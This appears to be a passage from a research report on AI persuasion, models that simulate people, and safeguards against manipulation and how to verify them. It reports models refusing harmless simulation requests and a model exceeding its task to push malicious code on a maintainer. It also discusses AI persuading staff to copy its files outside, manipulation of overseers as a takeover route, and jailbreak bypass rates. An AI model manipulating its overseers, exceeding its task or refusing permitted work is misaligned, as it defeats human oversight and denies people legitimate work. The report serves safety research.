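Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments have agreed to pay attention, whereas voters can ignore a message or close the door. Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 people who used a specially built chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure showed a slight effect. A single, openly persuasive conversation shifted other users' support by 21 points.

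Four in ten of the users the chatbot was meant to influence never saw its arguments, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The rest usually saw only a brief remark in a conversation about something else. Users also rated this chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it. A company that made its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully would risk losing more users.

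The researchers also used each user's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted chances had 2.4 times as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

Tadepalli's evidence supports the claim that reaching people is difficult, but it is weaker evidence that AI can't persuade them once they listen. If all the voters who replied to the campaign's chatbot had been as easy to move as the people in the openly persuasive conversations, the result would have shifted by less than 0.4 points, which is too small to detect in an election where the polls were wrong by four. AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test, because AI can make an advertisement cheaper without making it more convincing, and an advertisement can't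 respond to a voter's objections. Reports on covert operations include only the ones that somebody caught, which may be the clumsiest.

One real-world experiment did find large effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts using GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts were more successful than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. An experiment that forbids such lies could underestimate what an unscrupulous group could do. But the people on the forum had asked for arguments, so the experiment did not test whether AI can get the attention of people who would rather be left alone.

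Linch still gives more weight to the absence of visible effects. He estimates that today's AI is between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in general, which includes building relationships and movements as well as winning arguments. In his December article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), he adds that people whose jobs depend heavily on persuasion have not adopted language models any faster than other office workers. If AI were already as good as these professionals at many of their tasks, he would expect much faster adoption, as happened among programmers.

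These results make it unlikely that better human models will soon let someone secretly change the views of a whole country through ordinary chatbot conversations. A better model might help a manipulator choose a stronger argument, but they would still have to get people to listen. Predicting which messages people will open and answer could help with that, but the experiments that found large effects did not test this, because their participants were paid to take part or had asked for arguments.

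### A few well-placed people

The average effect on thousands of voters matters less if an AI system needs help from only one person. Suppose it asks ten employees to copy its files to an outside computer, and each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the combined chance that at least one agrees is about 18 per cent. If a better human model raised each employee's chance to 4 per cent, the combined chance would rise to about 34 per cent. An increase of two percentage points per person could be hard to measure even in a large experiment.

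The same improvement would matter much less if several people had to agree. If the system needed three managers to approve, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, it would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time. Doubling each manager's chance to 20 per cent would raise that to only 0.8 per cent. The existential risk added by a better human model therefore depends partly on how many people can make a disastrous decision alone.

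AI systems have already tried to influence people in such positions. AISI reports that during a cybersecurity test in summer 2026, an AI model went beyond the limits of its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Such a maintainer may regularly deal with code from strangers, so a convincing stranger might succeed without a detailed model of that person.

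Information about important people is also becoming cheaper. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can search. It answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated the dossiers as highly accurate, and half of them estimated that theirs would have taken a person at least 30 hours to compile. One dossier exposed an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden.

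A dossier on someone can make them easier to manipulate even if nobody can predict how they will react to an argument. A manipulator could use it to impersonate a relative, mention a private worry at the right moment or threaten to reveal an affair. These uses depend much more on finding facts than on predicting opinions, so holding back research on human models would not prevent them, and progress in that research might add little to them.

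Human models could contribute more to a plan that depends on a group. Linch's definition of persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do. For example, officers might support a coup because they believe other officers already do. A manipulator could try to identify which officers the others watch and what false signal would convince them. Today's models predict populations better than individuals, which might help, but nobody has tested them on anything like a coup.

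Linch thinks manipulation will be a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. He also thinks AI is reasonably likely to become much better at it than any human in the near future. But after new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, he concluded that AI might fully automate that research before becoming superhuman at persuasion. In that case, a system could become powerful by other means before it was especially good at manipulating people.

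Presidents and company directors have also long dealt with advisers who exaggerate threats or pursue their own interests. They can ask a rival adviser, delay a decision or refuse to act, and democracies have survived a lot of bad advice. That experience is less useful if the subject becomes too difficult for any human adviser to check. A director who has to ask one AI system whether another is safe depends on the answer, even if neither system is unusually persuasive.

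### Long relationships

Most experiments measure one conversation between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over human strangers may not extend to people whom the listener knows and trusts. An AI companion or assistant could become such a trusted source. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users who trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to shift more than the others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They had used the chatbot for only four weeks before it tried to persuade them.

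Stronger attachments can develop over a longer period. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes research in which people came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to systems that were moderately relationship-seeking. A company that wanted users to become attached might therefore need to find the right level of relationship-seeking, and a good human model could help it do so before release. But attachment to a chatbot does not mean that someone will obey it or that it can change their political views.

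Repeated persuasion could also matter, even though the effect of each attempt fades. Suppose an assistant moves someone's view by 1 point each month, and a fifth of the accumulated change fades before the next month. The total would level off at 5 points. If the assistant stopped, most of the change would disappear within a year. A government that wanted to keep its people compliant would have to keep control of the assistants as well as find persuasive arguments.

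Nobody knows whether repeated effects add up like this. In the study by Velez and colleagues, weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, but most users had heard very few of the arguments. People might also start to ignore the arguments an assistant repeats most.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, suggests another way persuasion could do lasting damage. Developers might make AI safe in a narrow sense, but people might not be wise enough to avoid the harm persuasive systems can do. For instance, every political movement might have assistants that faithfully do what it asks, including making its members more certain of what they already believe. If the members became unable to recognise their mistakes, they might respond badly to a later danger they could otherwise have survived. This could happen without any system deceiving its owner or seizing power.

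Better human models may add least to manipulation in a long relationship, because an AI assistant can learn directly from the person it talks to. After a year of daily conversations, it could have tried hundreds of approaches and seen which ones worked. Someone approaching a stranger has no such record and may get only one chance, so predicting the stranger's response in advance is more useful. The greatest additional danger from human-modelling research would therefore come from a model accurate enough to guide a single approach to someone with the power to make a disastrous decision. Today's models of individuals are far less accurate than that.

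## Which safeguards could prevent misuse for manipulation

Most safeguards depend on who controls the human model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can run a copy without those controls. A safeguard may stop a careless company or an amateur fraudster but not an intelligence service. It may also hinder people who protect others from manipulation, because they often need the same predictions as the manipulators.

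### Refusing to simulate reactions

Developers already train chatbots to refuse to write certain harmful messages, but this doesn't stop someone who already has the messages from asking which will work best. Bickley notes that GPT-4 might refuse to write anti-vaccination posts and still help pick the most damaging ones from a list. Hewitt and colleagues, who revealed this problem in a test with such posts, proposed "second-order guardrails", under which a model would also refuse to simulate people's reactions to harmful messages.

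A company could have a separate program check every request to its simulator, including both the message to be tested and what the user wants to learn about it. The program might let a user compare reminders to take medicine but block a request to find the vaccine rumour that most frightens parents.

Such a filter would miss some manipulative requests and block some legitimate ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is manipulative, and the filter blocks 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 90 manipulative ones and about 2,000 legitimate ones. Someone who reworded a blocked manipulative request ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting an answer, if the filter judged each version independently.

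Leading models already refuse some harmless requests to simulate people. When Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with other models, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 98 requests to play participants in published psychology and management experiments. GPT-6 Sol refused 127 requests to estimate people's traits from their writing, even after repeated attempts.

Second-order guardrails could hinder protective work even more. A health ministry that wants to know which rumours to rebut first needs the predictions that these guardrails block. Researchers also need them to measure how dangerous the technology is, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did. A company could exempt these users, but it would have to check who they were.

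Manipulative messages that look harmless are also hard to filter. A filter would probably allow a true sentence about heart attacks, even if the user wants to frighten patients into complying without thinking. A user could also split up the task by asking separately how much a message worries people, how far they trust its source and whether they would put off an appointment. The user could then combine the answers to work out which message manipulates best, without asking the simulator directly.

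These guardrails would mainly stop people who depend on a company's service. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that models anyone can download also predict the results of experiments well. Someone with a private copy of such a model can train it to stop refusing requests.

### Requiring accuracy

A company can also require the chatbot that does the persuading to tell the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such a rule in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. Afterwards, if the chatbot had misled a participant, the researchers told them so and had the chatbot correct its false claims.

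Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary version | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

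OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, and the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. Telling the chatbot to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and had no significant effect on its ability to argue against them.

Part of the reduction came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it still had only 64 per cent of the ordinary version's effect.

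The rule protects people from a developer or customer who wants persuasive messages but does not intend to deceive anyone. It would counteract the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues saw when they selected replies for persuasiveness. But Costello and colleagues put their rule in the chatbot's instructions, so a manipulator who writes those instructions can leave it out.

Training a model to be accurate makes a rule requiring accuracy harder to remove. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21 per cent of conversations, and participants' belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that usually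 resists such instructions, but manipulators can switch to one that doesn't.

A model can mislead people without making false statements. To suggest that officials are hiding the dangers of a vaccine, it could describe real recalls and lawsuits without mentioning how rare they are, and a fact-checker might approve every sentence. In the experiment with the accuracy rule, the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations still raised belief by about 5 points. A good human model could make this manipulation more effective by predicting which facts will lead people to a false conclusion.

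A ban on AI persuasion would prevent more manipulation than the accuracy rule, but it would also prevent many more beneficial uses. For example, it would rule out the chatbots in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which argued against conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. The accuracy rule would barely restrict such uses when the facts are well established. The rule may be less useful in the first days of an epidemic, when a chatbot limited to established facts would have little to say and people would disagree about what counted as accurate.

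Corrections can undo some of the damage. After the chatbot in the first experiment corrected its own false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, from the same kind of chatbot that had misled people, and a real manipulator wouldn't send one. A correction also comes too late if an engineer has already copied an AI system's files to an outside computer.

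False beliefs may spread less easily than these results suggest. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote social media posts and said whether they would publish them. After the chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

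### Training that penalises changing people's tastes

A system can influence people without making any claims of its own. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, do so just by selecting what to show. If developers train them to maximise engagement over a long period, they may learn to change users' tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting such changes before release and penalising them:

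1. The designers use records of what people saw and chose to train a model of how their tastes develop.
2. They use this model to simulate how the same people's tastes would develop under the new recommender.
3. They compare the result with a change they consider safe, such as the one that would occur if the system picked posts at random.
4. They subtract a penalty from the recommender's score when the two differ.

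Suppose an app fills a woman's news feed each week with either science stories or alarming ones. At first, the app gets 5 points of engagement from a week of science stories and 4 from a week of alarming ones. But a week of alarming stories changes her tastes, so the app gets 9 points from a second. The two-week total is 10 points for science stories and 13 for alarming ones, so a system that maximises engagement over both weeks chooses the alarming stories.

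With her original tastes, the two weeks of alarming stories would have earned only 8 points. The other 5 come from changing her tastes, so the penalty is 5. Subtracting it leaves the alarming stories with 8 points, so the system chooses science. If the designers subtracted only half the penalty, the alarming stories would score 10.5, and the system would choose them.

The method itself needs a human model. Suppose that model predicts that the second week of alarming stories will earn 5 points instead of 9. The penalty is then only 1 point, and if the app still counts actual engagement, the alarming stories score highest, with 12. A better human model strengthens this safeguard, but an unscrupulous company could also use it to find the stories that change people's tastes most.

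Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, whose tastes may be much easier to predict than real people's. Their learned model predicted the simulated users' tastes almost as well as the simulation's true rules did. By their measure of unwanted change, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35 per cent worse than a short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty.

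*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method that aims to remove the incentive to influence people instead of penalising the influence. It protects "delicate" states, such as political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and for which a good outcome is hard to specify. Ordinary training maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *a* is the system's action, *Z*(*a*) is the state of mind that the action produces, and *U* is the resulting score. The proposed method maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)), where *d* is a default action, so the system gets no credit for what it gains by changing the person's mind.

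If the news app shows science stories by default, the system scores both options by the woman's original tastes. Science gets 10 and the alarming stories get 8, so the system chooses science. In this example, subtracting Carroll and colleagues' penalty in full gives the same result.

However, removing the incentive to change her tastes does not prevent the system from changing them as a side effect. Suppose a week of alarming stories had originally been worth 6 points. Two weeks would then score 12 by her original tastes, so the system would choose them over science, and her tastes would still change. Carroll and colleagues' penalty could prevent this if the designers doubled it. The alarming stories would earn 15 points in all, 3 of them from the change in her tastes, and the doubled penalty would subtract 6, leaving 9.

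Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the protected state to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that can be opened by pressing in the right places but survives being knocked about. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, though, even the short-sighted recommender pushed users towards the same tastes, but less strongly.

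Farquhar and colleagues also show that designers generally can't use experiments to measure the effects they need beyond a single step. Over longer periods, they have to make assumptions about how a person's mind would have developed, so this method also needs a human model.

Designers could protect oversight in the same way, by treating reviewers' beliefs as a delicate state. In the transport example, the system would then gain nothing by changing what reviewers believed about a bad design. But it would also gain nothing by honestly explaining a good one, since that changes their beliefs too. This kind of training is poorly suited to tutors, and to chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, because they are meant to change beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept a similar drawback, since their penalty could discourage a harmless recommender that got people interested in chess.

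These methods only restrain developers who choose to use them. They might stop a company from manipulating users by accident, but a propagandist would train a model to influence people. Companies also have a commercial reason not to use them. In the news example, the app loses 3 of its 13 points of engagement.

### Consent and shadow twins

Limits on personal data could make models of individuals harder to build. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that uses a model of Diego, a patient with depression, to simulate him before changing his treatment. The model might predict whether involving his family would help him or destroy his trust in the clinic. An insurer might later want to use the same model to estimate whether he will keep to his treatment.

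Bonagiri and colleagues argue that the clinic should need a new justification, an independent review and Diego's fresh consent before anyone uses the twin for insurance. They also want him to be able to find out what simulations the clinic runs and correct errors in the twin. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, and limits what organisations can use it for.

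Such rules mainly restrain clinics, employers and other organisations that regulators can inspect. They still allow interview studies like that of Park and colleagues, but people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. For example, if people who distrust the authorities refuse, a simulation based on the rest might underestimate how many would disobey a quarantine.

Consent offers little protection against "shadow twins", which are digital twins built without the person's knowledge, because people can't ask a fraudster to delete a twin they don't know exists. The profiling agent that Paleka and colleagues tested can cheaply gather the material for such a twin from public sources.

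Ye and colleagues say an advantage of Chiron is that it can estimate people's traits from old posts, interviews or historical texts, without a questionnaire. Both a historian studying letters and someone building a shadow twin need this feature. Chiron's training data included tweets from people with recorded mental-health conditions, and one of its tasks was to identify the condition. Chiron's trait estimates are still rough, which limits what a manipulator can learn about one person.

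Someone could also model Diego without using any of his data, by modelling "patients like Diego". Bonagiri and colleagues would therefore apply the rules whenever someone makes claims about a particular person's mind and acts on those claims, whatever data the model used. This would cover more cases than requiring consent to data collection would, but a regulator would still have to discover that someone was using the model.

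### Population-only models and approved users

Researchers could avoid modelling individuals. Chiron's population training used virtual participants instead of real people's answers, so Ye and colleagues could have released a version with only that training.

A population model can still come close to describing one person if the user can enter any description. "American women over 60" is a large group, but "a recently divorced 47-year-old safety engineer in Seattle who worries about money" might fit only one woman. A company could prevent this by offering a fixed list of large groups instead of a text box, but it couldn't impose that list on people who had downloaded the model.

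Most policy planners would lose little if developers could model only populations, not individuals, because personal data barely improved the digital twins' predictions in new studies. But this restriction would prevent developers from modelling one reviewer's mistakes, which could help them correct that reviewer's ratings. It also wouldn't stop a ruler from simulating a country's reaction to a cancelled election, or a propagandist from ranking anti-vaccine posts.

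For uses like these, a company could restrict access to approved users. It could check who they are, ask what they plan to do and keep a record of their requests. A health ministry could then use the simulator to study harmful rumours that the public can't test on it. AISI's policy limits access to persuasion transcripts in a similar way.

Each additional user makes a failure more likely. If a company approves 500 organisations, and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of misusing the simulator or letting an outsider use it, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 39 per cent. An approved user could also ask the simulator many thousands of questions and train a private copy on the answers. Limiting the number of questions would make this harder, but simulating a national crisis may require many questions.

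The approval process could favour those already in power. A government would easily pass an identity check, while a new opposition party or a small newspaper might not. Unless courts and opposition parties also had access, the safeguard could block fraudsters but still let a president use the simulator to stay in power.

### Chiron's terms of release

In their ethics statement, Ye and colleagues write that Chiron is for scientific research only and rule out its use for covert surveillance, unauthorised profiling and automated decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or medical diagnosis. They also warn that someone could use such a model for targeted manipulation. Yet the paper's first page has public links to Chiron's code, model and data.

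A legal restriction limiting Chiron to research would have to come from the terms attached to its own files, because a sentence in a paper is not a licence and the licence of the underlying model is permissive. Chiron builds on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the Apache-2.0 licence according to *Qwen3.6 27B A2.8B*, the Hugging Face page of a smaller model that a developer made from it. That licence allows anyone to use, change and sell the software. Ye and colleagues also note that each dataset they used remains subject to its original licence and terms of access.

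A research-only licence would give the developers a legal claim against, say, an advertising company that sold Chiron's profiles, but it would not help them identify an anonymous fraudster or recall downloaded copies. Training the model to refuse some requests would also offer little protection, because modifying a model can cost little. The developer of the smaller Qwen model removed some of the original's layers and then repaired the damage with about $53 of computing time.

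Open release is common in this field. Binz posted *Psych-101*, the data used to train Centaur, under the same Apache-2.0 licence. *HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links to a public dataset, code and model covering 244 personality traits and psychological patterns, including cognitive biases and responses to social pressure. AI models wrote its training conversations, which include the characters' private thoughts as well as their speech and actions. A manipulator could use the model to practise on characters with particular weaknesses, but the conversations don't record how real people reacted.

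Open release benefits science because other researchers can check the results. Bickley warns that a company can change or withdraw its model without notice, which can make findings based on it impossible to repeat. An archive that kept a fixed version and let approved researchers run tests on it would preserve much of this benefit without publishing the weights. But the archive would cost more to run than open release, and researchers without the right connections might struggle to get access.

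### Removing knowledge of people

Removing a model's knowledge of people would restrict even someone with a private copy. Rathi and Radford showed that filtering the training data works for well-defined subjects such as medicine, but most developers want to change a model they have already trained. "Unlearning" methods train such a model further until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge.

Models often recover what they have supposedly unlearned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they were meant to have lost, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first set. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the training data held up more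 than ten times as well against retraining as methods applied after training.

Knowledge of people is spread through nearly all human writing, and its harmful uses are hard to separate from its helpful ones. A chatbot that didn't know that frightened patients often put off seeing a doctor couldn't exploit their fear, but it also wouldn't know to reassure them. A model without knowledge of people would lose most of its value for inferring what people want or finding agreements between rivals.

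Someone could also restore the knowledge that was filtered out by retraining the model on a dataset such as *Psych-101*, a single 859-megabyte file of training examples that fits on a memory stick. Without retraining, a user could paste survey results into the prompt, since filtered models can still use information given there.

Developers might have more success withholding narrower information. A company could search the training data for the names of its own safety staff and remove documents about them. This would barely reduce the system's general ability and would make it slightly harder for the system to manipulate the people who oversee it. It would help much less if the system could search the internet or read the company's email.

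### Laws against manipulation

Laws can also punish manipulators who use their own copy of a model. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

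Both bans took effect in February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, though not the bans, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for systems designed to influence how people vote begin in December 2027.

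The ban on manipulation could apply to a chatbot that lies to patients until they give up a treatment they need. It does not cover most protective uses, such as reminders to take medicine, because they do not impair judgement or cause harm. But a prosecutor would have to show that a technique seriously impaired people's judgement and led them to a different decision, which is hard when a message changes the decisions of only a few people in a hundred.

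The ban also applies less clearly to a simulator than to a chatbot. A simulator may only rank messages, which a campaign then sends by ordinary email, so its makers could argue that the AI system never used a manipulative technique on anyone. The high-risk rules for elections have a similar gap, because they exclude systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. It is debatable whether that exclusion covers a simulator that chooses a campaign's messages.

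The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't limit an intelligence service that simulates foreign officials for those purposes. It also exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Act's fines may deter a company, but they are imposed after a violation and can't undo a takeover by an AI system. They are also unlikely to be enforced against a ruler who has abolished elections.

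To reduce such risks, developers have to act before they release a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four main risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce. This category covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, including a system's attempts to manipulate the few engineers who can release it. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the underlying duties are law under the EU's AI Act, which gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

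These duties apply mainly to very large models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The usual estimate of training operations is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and *D* is the number of pieces of text it trains on. Chiron's underlying model uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass the threshold only after training on more than 500 trillion pieces of text, far more than developers normally use. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but the rules for a leading chatbot would usually not cover a specialised human model, even if it predicted people better than the chatbot did.

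## How the safeguards could be verified

EU law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, but a developer can say it has done so without making a claim that anyone could test. To make a testable claim, the developer has to specify the harm, the people or systems the safeguard must stop, the conditions of use, and how often the safeguard may fail.

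### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

A company could make a checkable claim about its safeguards, such as that people with no special training, using ordinary accounts, will get its simulator to rank false vaccine rumours in fewer than 1 attempt in 100. Outside testers could then recruit such people, pay them for each success and count how often they succeed. A claim like "Nobody can use our simulator for manipulation" is too vague to check.

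The conditions have to include the number of attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons. In November 2026 this was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44 per cent chance of getting past Neon's safeguards at least once, and a 13 per cent chance with Astra's.

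A claim that a safeguard never fails would almost certainly be false. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI tested could be bypassed in some way. But the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A company could therefore claim that a bypass takes a skilled team at least a certain number of hours, and testers could check this claim.

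Developers can make a claim more credible by setting the pass mark before they see the results. For example, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways past its safeguards against weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. It compared an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. Readers could check that announcement against the goal set eight months earlier. But Anthropic judged its own success, and matching those outsiders doesn't show that the safeguards would stop an intelligence service.

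Broad claims are easier to check when they are split into narrower ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. A developer could similarly split the claim that its model won't manipulate the staff who oversee it. Critics could then, for example, accept the evidence about what the model can do but dispute whether staff would notice an attempt.

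### Trials with real people

The most direct way to test for manipulation is to let a system try it on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine such experiments by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

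Another language model checked Gemini's replies on public policy for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini was given only a hidden goal. The higher figure shows that Gemini can use these techniques, while the lower one is closer to showing how often it tends to use them without being told to, although developers don't normally give a chatbot a hidden goal.

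The researchers measured separately whether the conversations worked, by recording changes in people's beliefs and asking them to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus. More manipulation often did not produce more change. On public policy, both versions of Gemini did better than the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those who heard attacks on another group were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have tried fear mainly on people who were already resisting.

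Verification needs to measure both a model's propensity to manipulate and its influence. A developer who trains a model to stop using manipulative techniques can show that its propensity to manipulate has fallen, but not that it has less influence. A trial that measures only influence can't distinguish manipulation from fair persuasion.

Verification also needs separate tests for each use and place. Gemini had the most influence on investments and the least on supplements. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A successful test of a British investment adviser would therefore be weak evidence about an Indian health chatbot.

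Ethics also limits these trials, because researchers can't set out to cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore invented the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants the truth afterwards. They studied single conversations and did not test AI as a tool for people running influence campaigns, so their results don't cover campaigns that use a simulator to choose messages.

No one testing for manipulation can recruit thousands of the engineers who decide whether to release a powerful AI system. Developers could instead run a mock release decision with safety staff from other companies, but people who had agreed to take part in a manipulation test would probably be more suspicious than on an ordinary working day.

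### How large the trials have to be

Suppose half of the people in a comparison group choose the riskier of two investments, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot changes that share. They usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. The number of people they need in each group is then about:

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*² = 3.92 / *δ*²

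Here *δ* is the change in the share, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice when half of people say yes. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent false-positive rate and the 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting a shift of 5 percentage points takes about 1,570 people per group, and a shift of 1 point takes about 39,200. If a human model added half a point to a chatbot's influence, researchers would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it.

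By this formula, even Google DeepMind's trial was fairly small. If participants were divided evenly, about 1,120 people in each subject area took each version of the test, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points. Some measures of belief included only part of each group. The two versions of Gemini could therefore have differed by several points without the trial producing a significant result.

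Developers should report the largest harm consistent with their results and compare it with a limit they set beforehand, because the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove safety. If a trial with 1,570 people per group measured no difference, the true shift could still be as large as 3.5 points in either direction. With 39,200 people per group, it could be as large as 0.7 points.

Harm concentrated in a small group of users is especially hard to detect from averages. Suppose a chatbot manipulates only the most vulnerable 2 per cent of its users, and raises the share of them who make a dangerous choice from 25 to 75 per cent. The share across all users would rise by only 1 percentage point, and a trial would need tens of thousands of people to detect that. A trial with vulnerable people alone would need fewer than 20 per group, but researchers would have to identify those people and be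 willing to put them at risk.

Developers can also count failures directly, such as replies that lie to a user. If they find none in 3,000 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1 per cent, because at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A chatbot with ten million daily conversations and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would fail 10,000 times a day. If a safeguard works in all of *n* trials, that rules out failure rates above about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, testers would therefore need three million trials without a failure.

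The trials also have to be independent. If testers hold 100 conversations with each of 30 simulated users, conversations with the same user will resemble each other. If the correlation between those conversations is 0.1, all 3,000 provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the true failure rate could be about 1.1 per cent even if the testers see no failures. Weilnhammer and colleagues held 90 conversations with each chatbot in their mental-health test, so even a chatbot with no failures in the test could have had a true failure rate above 3 per cent.

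### Simulated people as test subjects

Three million conversations with real people would be impractical, so developers have a strong reason to use simulated respondents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out when researchers can rely on simulated respondents.

To explore how a chatbot might cause harm, a tester can run it with 100,000 simulated users, pick out the worst conversations and then test whether what the chatbot did in them also affects real people. A trial is unnecessary if a reply is obviously dangerous, such as one telling a simulated patient to stop taking insulin.

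It is much riskier to assume that a simulation is valid in a new setting because it matched people in an earlier one. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a match cannot rule out systematic errors. For example, when Cui and colleagues repeated psychology experiments with language models, the worst model produced significant effects in 83 per cent of the cases where the human experiments had found none. A developer who relied on such results might discard a safeguard that worked.

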